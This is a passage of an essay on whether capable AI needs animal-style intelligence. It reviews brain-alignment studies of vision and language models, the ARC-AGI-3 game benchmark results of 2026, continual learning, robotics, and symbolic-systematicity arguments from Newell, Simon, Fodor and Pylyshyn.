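In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that brain-fit scores are only correlations. In ordinary photographs, cat-shaped things also have cat fur, so a network that relies on fur could predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. To find out which clue each system uses, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed, as Geirhos and colleagues did.

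*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this worry. The study compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos. By the usual method, the best networks predicted activity in a person's visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain did. But very different networks tied for the top scores, so the scores can't show which of them works like a brain.

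They then used a stricter test, which checked whether networks match a brain area's profile, meaning how well its activity predicts each area of another person's brain. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, predicts some areas better than others. Each area has its own profile, which is much the same from person to person. No network reproduced these profiles as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video and scored highest on the ordinary test, did poorly for most areas. A V-JEPA 2 layer can predict V1 about as well as it predicts later areas, which suggests that it mixes information that the brain handles in separate stages.

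Grid cells are neurons in a part of the brain that helps animals navigate. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 two teams reported similar units in networks that had learned to keep track of their position from their own movements, which suggested that the task itself produced the pattern. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 such networks. Nearly all of them learned the task, but only about 10% developed anything like grid cells, and whether they did depended on details such as how the designers had encoded positions in the network's output.

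Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their 2019 theory of how such networks form grids predicts which choices will produce them. Even so, thousands of networks learned the task without grid-like units, so the animal's mechanism is one of several solutions to it.

### Language models and the language areas

To compare language models with brains, researchers record volunteers' brain activity as they read sentences or listen to stories, and give the model the same words. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-2 XL, an early language model, accounted for all the explainable variation in one set of recordings. They also found that models better at predicting the next word were better at predicting brain activity, and took this as evidence that the brain itself works by predicting words.

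In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same three sets of recordings. The 2021 study had picked its test sentences at random, so the sentences just before and after them were often in the training data. Brain activity changes slowly, so it looks similar for neighbouring sentences whatever they mean. To show how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a dummy model that used no information about language and only treated nearby sentences as similar. It predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better.

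When they held out whole passages instead, the dummy's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL could still predict some of the brain activity. But much simpler information accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained: word position, the rate at which words arrived and, in one set of recordings, a list of numbers for each word that stays the same whatever the sentence. Among models that use context, those better at predicting words were not reliably better at predicting brain activity. The researchers limit this conclusion to the three sets of recordings, and note that larger studies with longer stories often do find a link between the two.

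*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models predicted activity in similar brain regions for all three languages. If a model processed language in the same order as the brain, its early layers should best predict the earlier stages of the brain's processing, and its late layers the later stages. Yang and colleagues found little sign of this pattern. They also found that representations that use context did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word lists.

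Their models received only one sentence of about 15 words at a time, which may have hidden some of the benefit of context. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that the order of a model's layers did match the timing of brain responses, and that the match improved with larger models and longer contexts. It is therefore still unsettled whether models and brains go through similar stages.

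The best evidence for a real resemblance comes from experiments that use a model to choose the stimuli. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), researchers used a GPT-based model to pick sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had those effects in new volunteers. The response depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed a sentence was. This shows that the model captures something that affects these areas, but not that the model and the brain compute it in the same way.

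The resemblance also covers only part of what language models can do. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' fit to the brain's language areas rose as they learned grammar and levelled off after a few billion tokens, while their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. This makes sense because people with brain damage confined to the language areas can lose their language and still do mathematics. So a good fit to those areas can't show that a model reasons as people do.

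### Whether networks converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such resemblances. Their Platonic representation hypothesis holds that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains: if pictures, text and brain activity all reflect the same reality, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

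A common test measures whether two networks treat the same items as similar. From, say, a thousand captioned photographs, researchers pick one. They list the ten photographs that a vision network represents as most similar to it, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. If three of the listed photographs have their captions on the other list, the score is 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether this counted as strong agreement.

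*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questioned how much of the trend was real. Similarity scores can rise simply because networks get bigger, or because researchers compare many layers and report the best match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), after a correction for chance matches, larger networks were still more alike in which items they placed close together, but the trend in measures of the overall layout largely disappeared. Two networks might both place beagles next to terriers but differ in how far they place dogs from sofas.

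In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction could have removed the trend because of how it handles the best match across layers. Agreement about neighbours is therefore fairly well established, but agreement about the overall layout is still an open question. Part of the agreement may also arise because many networks learn from overlapping collections of internet text and pictures.

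### How synapses learn

Backpropagation needs information that a neuron isn't known to have. Suppose a unit feeds an output through a weight of 2, and the output is 0.7 too low. To correct the unit's incoming weights, backpropagation multiplies 0.7 by 2. In a brain, that 2 would be the strength of a synapse further along the pathway. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and nobody has found a way for a neuron to detect the strength of the synapses beyond it.

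Biologists have observed a more local process, in which a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, their relative timing and nearby chemicals. Sho Yagishita and colleagues (2014) found that dopamine enlarged synapses in mouse brain tissue only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the synapse had been active. This fits well with the idea that dopamine is a teaching signal. But dopamine carries much the same signal to a great many synapses, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate correction for each weight.

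The gap between backpropagation and learning in brains may be narrower than it looks. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights instead of exact copies of the forward ones, and small networks still learned. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues (2018) found that this method and others like it did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. In 2019, however, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet by using return connections that learn to mirror the forward ones. These experiments show that a brain could do something similar, but they don't show that any brain does.

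### Where the resemblance holds

In terms of Marr's levels, networks and brains are most alike in what they compute, such as errors in predicted reward or the identity of an object. They are partly alike in how they represent things. They often treat the same items as similar, but they can use different cues and process them in a different order. Nobody has demonstrated much resemblance in their physical machinery or in how their connections change. The premise that networks work without animal mechanisms is therefore roughly right about the detailed mechanisms, but wrong if it means that networks and brains share nothing important.

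The features that networks share with brains may also matter for performance. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compares language models whose further training weakened their fit to brain recordings with models whose training preserved it. The models with the weakened fit did worse on linguistic tasks. In vision, however, when Gokce and colleagues trained a transformer on brain recordings as well as photographs, its average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at naming objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

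## Learning from little data, learning on the job and acting in the physical world

Even people impressed by neural networks often say that animals are better at learning from little data, learning permanently while they work, and handling the physical world. These are the best remaining candidates for abilities that require animal-style intelligence. If networks still can't do one of them, that is some evidence that capable systems need it. If they now can, it matters whether engineers had to borrow something from animals or just trained the same kind of network more.

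### A child's worth of words

A child learns to talk from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is about 100,000 times as much text as the higher estimate.

Since 2023, researchers in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge have been testing how much of this text a model can do without. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants may use at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. They can go over the text ten times and use as much computation as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The amount of text is roughly what a child encounters, but *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first collections was language of the kind children meet, and that much of the rest came from sources like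 Wikipedia.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Small models do well at this. After the first round, the organizers reported that the best designs had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanked-out words. After training on 100 million words, it got about 86% of the BLiMP pairs right.

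GPT-BERT did much worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world. In one EWoK item, a piano is in front of Ali, Ali turns left, and the model has to infer that the piano is now on Ali's right. GPT-BERT scored about 58%, where guessing would give 50%. *Squeezing More from Limited Data* treats EWoK scores as noisy, but noise is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap this large. Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters seem able to learn a lot of grammar, but they need far more text to learn common sense.

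The winning methods are not especially child-like. In 2025 the best system in the 10-million-word track, by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser, again learned by filling in blanks, and it changed which words it blanked out as training went on. Entrants who tried to copy children more closely have had less success. In 2024 no entry in the track that combined words with pictures beat the organizers' baseline. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reported no more success with conversation, or with reinforcement learning inspired by child development. More computation on the same text did help in 2024.

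A model could also score well without learning the way a child does, so the organizers measure that separately. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes that year's tests, which check whether human readers slow down at words the model predicts poorly, and whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

Yann LeCun argues that children only seem to learn from little data because people count the words and leave out everything else. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun puts the flow of information through the optic nerves at about 2 megabytes a second, which gives

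16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

At roughly four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's training text comes to about half of that. But raw bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, since a minute looking at a blank wall counts as much as a minute watching someone cook. Children born blind also learn to talk, and Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman showed in 1985 that they even use words like "look" and "see" sensibly. Sight therefore can't fully explain how children manage with so few words. Hearing, touch and inborn structure remain possible explanations, and BabyLM can't separate them.

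### Games without instructions

How much data a system needs in total is a separate question from how much it needs to learn something new after training. The squirrels that adjusted to a bendy beam in five tries already had years of jumping experience, and a pretrained network has already trained on trillions of tokens.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built a set of 135 small video games called ARC-AGI-3 to measure how fast people and machines learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games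 are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The designers also tried to remove anything a player could know from culture. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go". They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that one shape can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. Psychologists find much of this knowledge in young infants. The knowledge people bring to the games is therefore close to inborn, while a network must acquire the equivalent in training.

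Nearly 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games at a test centre in San Francisco, usually about ten to a game. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one, but they are not easy. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one of the 25 public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The figures for all 25 add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

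### How the scoring works

For each level, the designers take the people who completed it and find the median number of actions they used. A machine's score on that level is

level score = (median human actions ÷ machine's actions)²

with a maximum of 115%, and zero for a level the machine doesn't finish. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. Later levels also carry more weight. Suppose a machine plays a game with five levels:

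| Level | Weight | Median human actions | Machine's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% |

The score for the game is (1 × 100 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15, or about 32%, even though the machine finished four of the five levels and used at most twice as many moves as a person on each. Without the squaring, the score would be about 43%.

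The squaring penalizes machines that get through a level by trying everything. It also makes low scores look worse than they would on most tests. A perfect score is well above what an ordinary person achieves, because the human figure for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck there. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

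### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the private games, at 0.5%. At launch the foundation wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough for paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, still a very poor result for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics.

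OpenAI attributed this to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. After every move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its short reply. Once the record of the game got too long, it also deleted the oldest part, so Sol had to work out the game almost from scratch at each turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material instead of losing it. On the public games, which are easier, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

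In September, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the second harness the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarized a further set of results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
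|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (easier public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The harness alone can't explain Astra's September result, despite the criticism summed up in the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Sol had the same kind of help and got 38.3% on easier games. With the standard harness, which gave neither model that help, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. The adapter also adds memory, not advice about how to play. An earlier, more tailored harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

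OpenAI lets users choose how long Astra thinks before it answers. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on that setting. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with the setting at "none". This suggests that Astra could largely make up for a bad memory by thinking longer, but hardly needed to once it could remember.

With the adapter and maximum thinking time, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it "understands" a game's mechanics.

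### Astra's shorthand

While playing, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for mechanisms of particular colours. In another it noted the turn, its coordinates, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic model of the game, containing the objects, the rules for how they interact and the sequence of moves to make. Other models had done something similar, but less precisely.

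ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat, one for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on screen. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize doesn't treat these runs as a fair comparison with people.

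Some researchers had already made models work this way on purpose. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude models write out each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what they had seen and plan inside it. In the standard harness Astra invented its notation without any such instructions. A squirrel presumably doesn't learn a new branch by writing algebra about it, so this looks like a case of fast learning by a method that is not an animal's. (It is one of ours, of course, and Astra will have met plenty of algebra in its training data.)

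### What the games leave out

Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. ARC Prize also calculated that a brain using 20 watts for 90 minutes consumes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, worth 0.6 cents. A tester got through about nine games in that time, which works out to less than a tenth of a cent per game, so Astra cost roughly 500,000 times as much as the brain's electricity. The real gap in energy must be smaller, because Astra's retail price also has to cover chips and staff.

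ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which isn't true of much of life. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

A developer could also generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, on purpose or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

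Even with that doubt, the result removes one popular argument. Until 2026, people could point to a simple unfamiliar game and say that a person would understand it in minutes while a network would struggle. That is no longer true of these games, and the network succeeded without a body, drives or a childhood. It relied instead on an enormous amount of earlier training, and the gap in total data between networks and people remains as wide as ever. One result hints that this gap could shrink. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner of the previous year's competition scored 24.03%, though on a private set.

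### Why networks forget

Astra learned each game without any change to its weights. Changing weights on the job is risky because a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can occur even in a single unit with two weights.

Both weights start at 0. For task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5. For task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 0. With the second input at 0, only the first weight affects the output, and training lowers it to 0.

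| Training | Weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B mixed | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

After learning B, the unit gets A wrong. The weights 0 and 1 solve both tasks perfectly, and gradient descent finds them if the examples are mixed. But training on B alone does nothing to preserve what the unit learned from A. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in a larger network. After it had learned to add one to a number, they taught it to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one.

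The simplest way to keep a neural network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones is to keep mixing in old examples. Brains may do this too. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while it explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterwards. A year later James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that such replay lets the rest of the brain absorb new memories gradually without wiping out old ones. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published another method, which makes weights harder to change if they mattered for earlier tasks. They took the idea partly from synapses that become more stable after learning.

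A less well-known problem is that networks trained on many tasks in sequence can become worse at learning new ones, as well as forgetting old ones. Sutton and several colleagues, led by Shibhansh Dohare, trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler network would do. Resetting a few little-used units from time to time largely prevented this decline, so the problem seems to lie in the standard training method rather than in neural networks as such.

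### What notes can replace

Developers mostly avoid these problems by leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model a better memory. ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence of how far this approach can go. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and code it may reuse. Without training any weights on the test games, the agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor and no internet access.

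A long context (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) can partly substitute for learning on the job, but it fills up fast. One picture of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's software uses about one token per cell. The 175,000 tokens that OpenAI allowed Sol would hold about 42 pictures, not counting Sol's own reasoning. A model that needs several hundred moves therefore has to summarize what it has seen, and it loses whatever the summary leaves out.

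Notes work best for things that people could also write down, like a customer's preferences or the rules of a game. It is less clear that they can replace skills that come with practice. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle or perform surgery just by reading about it. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether notes would be enough for such skills, because most of its games take people only a few minutes and each game is scored separately.

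Sutton thinks notes will never be enough because of the "big world hypothesis", which he and Khurram Javed set out in 2024. The hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent in it, so no agent can store the right response to every situation in advance. At best, it can learn what matters in its current situation and discard what no longer does. Bigger computers help less than one might expect, because the world becomes more complicated as the other computers in it get bigger too.

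It is hard to dispute that an agent that can't know everything in advance has to adapt, but for their conclusion to follow, Sutton and Javed would also need to show that some of this adaptation has to happen in the weights. Astra adapted by reading its own notes. Changing the weights may well be necessary for an agent that works for years rather than minutes, but developers can take a middle option and retrain often. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor said it was updating the model behind its code suggestions on users' reactions and releasing a new version about every two hours. This differs from an animal's continual learning because every user gets the same update and the training still happens in a separate stage. Still, it means that freezing a model after release is as much a choice about cost and safety as a fixed limit of the technology.

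Of the three abilities, learning on the job provides the strongest remaining case for animal-style intelligence. Methods for preventing neural networks from forgetting what they have learned were partly inspired by brains, and no widely used model yet learns permanently from each day's work.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it had been fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. People usually call this Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and people do these things so well that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he argued that we find it hard because we are not very good at it yet.

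Language models seem to support Moravec's view that physical skills are intrinsically harder to build than reasoning because they evolved earlier. Models now prove famous theorems, but no robot can be trusted to tidy an arbitrary kitchen. Another possible explanation is that robots mostly lack data. People have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning, but almost nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers while folding a shirt. A robot also has to practise in real time and can break things, while AlphaZero could play millions of games in hours without damaging anything. If the problem is mostly a shortage of data, robots should improve as developers collect more.

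### House cats and teenage drivers

LeCun is the best-known defender of the view that physical skill needs a different kind of system. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds what he calls world models. He often says that no AI system understands the physical world as well as a house cat, which can plan a jump onto a crowded shelf without having learned from text. He also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies with far more recorded driving have spent many years developing self-driving cars.

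LeCun doesn't think more text would fix this. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next token because there are only so many tokens. No one can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in it, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is both unpredictable and useless. His proposal is a network that turns what it sees into a more abstract description and predicts only that:

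predicted next state = f(current state, action)

To plan, the system imagines several sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and picks the one that ends nearest to its goal.

Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no robot in it, and then learned the effects of actions from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere else. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it still falls some way short of a cat's abilities.

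The teenager is a weaker example than it sounds, because a new driver has spent about 17 years learning how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do before the 20 hours of practice begin. Cars also now drive themselves. A study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. LeCun can fairly reply that Waymo needed detailed maps, laser sensors and far more experience than any teenager. That supports his point about efficiency, but driving evidently doesn't require a mind like a teenager's.

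A world model isn't especially animal-like either. If the term means something that predicts the results of actions and lets a system plan, then Astra built one in text for each game. But LeCun wants a model that can handle continuous, messy surroundings, which a game on a grid doesn't test.

### Robots that learn

Some robots already beat people at narrow physical skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a small drone that raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with some corrections from real flights. Learning from one's own actions is a mark of animal intelligence, but Swift did nearly all of this learning without a physical body.

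General-purpose robots have gained more from human data. Google DeepMind's RT-2, also from 2023, started from a network pretrained on text and pictures from the web and then learned to output movements. In situations that weren't in its robot training, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which hadn't been trained on the web data. Training on web text and pictures therefore appears to help a machine act in the physical world.

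In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced a later model in the same line, Gemini Robotics, and showed it folding origami and packing a snack into a bag. But doing a task in a demonstration is easier than doing it reliably all day. A robot that packed one car part a minute with 96% success would still fail more than twice an hour.

A language model can also direct a robot without further training. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google gave a model trained on text and code a few examples of commands paired with short programs. The model then wrote programs for new commands, and real robots carried them out. But ready-made routines recognized the objects and moved the robot, so the model did the reasoning without the perception and movement that Moravec considered hard.

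Robots also improve with practice. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence let its robots learn from their own attempts and from people's corrections, after the usual training on human demonstrations. This more than doubled how much they got done in an hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. So the physical gap is closing partly through more ordinary training data and partly through trying, failing and adjusting, which animals also do, but which these robots did without needing hunger or fear.

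## The argument that thought needs symbols

While some critics of neural networks worry about data, memory or bodies, others make an older argument that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. On this view, anything that can think must be a symbolic system, even if it has little else in common with an animal.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote some of the first AI programs. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains physical patterns, called symbols, that combine into expressions, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions.

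An expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to affect that thing, or to behave in a way that depends on it. The word "milk" on a shopping list designates milk because the shopper can use it to find the right shelf. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. A shopper interprets "buy two if they're on offer" by following the instruction.

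Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that people could organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They accepted that this could be false. They supported sufficiency with two decades of programs that solved puzzles, played games and scheduled work. Their evidence for necessity came from psychologists' recordings of volunteers thinking aloud as they solved problems. Symbolic programs could model much of what the volunteers did. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of a rival theory precise enough to turn into a program as evidence.

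Neural networks are now such a rival. The evidence for necessity was also thin from the start, because it came from a single species.

A language model might seem to refute the hypothesis, since nobody programmed it with symbols for the things its output describes. The hypothesis can't be defended just by pointing out that language models run on ordinary computers, which closely fit Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system. Weather simulations run on ordinary computers too, and that doesn't show that storms manipulate symbols.

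The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during the ARC-AGI-3 games provide a better defence. They stood for moving parts of the game, lasted until Astra changed them, and contained plans that it then carried out. The notes come close to Newell and Simon's definition, although no engineer designed the notation. Newell and Simon could therefore be right that capable systems need symbols, even if LeCun is right that engineers don't have to build them in.

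### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn aimed a more specific argument at neural networks, which were then becoming popular under the name of connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
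2. Symbolic systems explain this, because they build both thoughts from the same parts.
3. Nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees it.

The argument's conclusion is that the mind is a symbolic system at the level of thoughts, and that a neural network can at best be the way the brain implements that system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed that thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle to the number of thoughts a person can have. People easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which every verse adds another clause. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland countered with the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited memory, since people often do better with more time or a pencil and paper.

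Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks had the wrong kind of memory for productive thought. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can use a longer memory tape without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. This objection is much weaker now, because a language model can write notes in a file and read them back without any change to its weights. Connectionists also doubted that finite minds have unlimited abilities, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied more on systematicity, which doesn't require anything unlimited.

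They compared an unsystematic speaker to someone who has memorized a phrase book. A tourist could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. If their grammar allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then it allows all four sentences that "loves" can make from them. (Vocabulary is different. Knowing the word "cat" doesn't help anyone with "deciduous conifer".)

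Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals are systematic too. They were prepared to bet that few animals can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but cannot learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. If they are right about this and about what explains it, people who say machines need animal-style intelligence partly agree with people who say machines need symbols.

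Reasoning follows the same pattern. Anyone who can infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A symbolic program handles both cases with one rule that detaches part of the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined a network with one unit for each whole statement and a separate connection from each unit to the conclusion. Such a network could easily have one connection and lack the other. It could even handle statements with one, three or five parts but not two, four or six.

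Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumes connectionists do without structured representations, when many had been trying to build structure into their networks.

### A language with four sentences

Even a network that never makes a mistake may leave something unexplained. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate this with a group of minds that share a tiny language. The language has two names, a and b, and one relation, R, which might mean "saw". Its only sentences are aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb.

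A network could store the four sentences as a list, without analysing them into parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas think this is probably the most efficient way to store so small a language. Every mind with the full list would behave perfectly systematically, but the list doesn't explain why every such mind has all four sentences. If you cross out bRa, the remaining three are just as good a list. A symbolic system instead stores a, b, R and the rule "name, R, name", and all four sentences follow from these.

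Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted connectionists to explain why such minds are always systematic. They never denied that a network could behave systematically, because they thought a network might implement a symbolic system. But they would not let connectionists simply stipulate that every network with a unit for aRb also has one for bRa, since that doesn't explain what makes this happen. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in 2023 to have met the challenge with a trained network. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that good test results alone can't meet it, and they also dispute the results.

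Symbolic systems don't strictly guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that a rule could allow only a in the first position, letting the system represent aRb but not bRa. They answer that such a rule is more complicated and would need special justification. That seems fair, but it replaces the guarantee with a claim about which systems are simplest, and connectionists can make such claims too.

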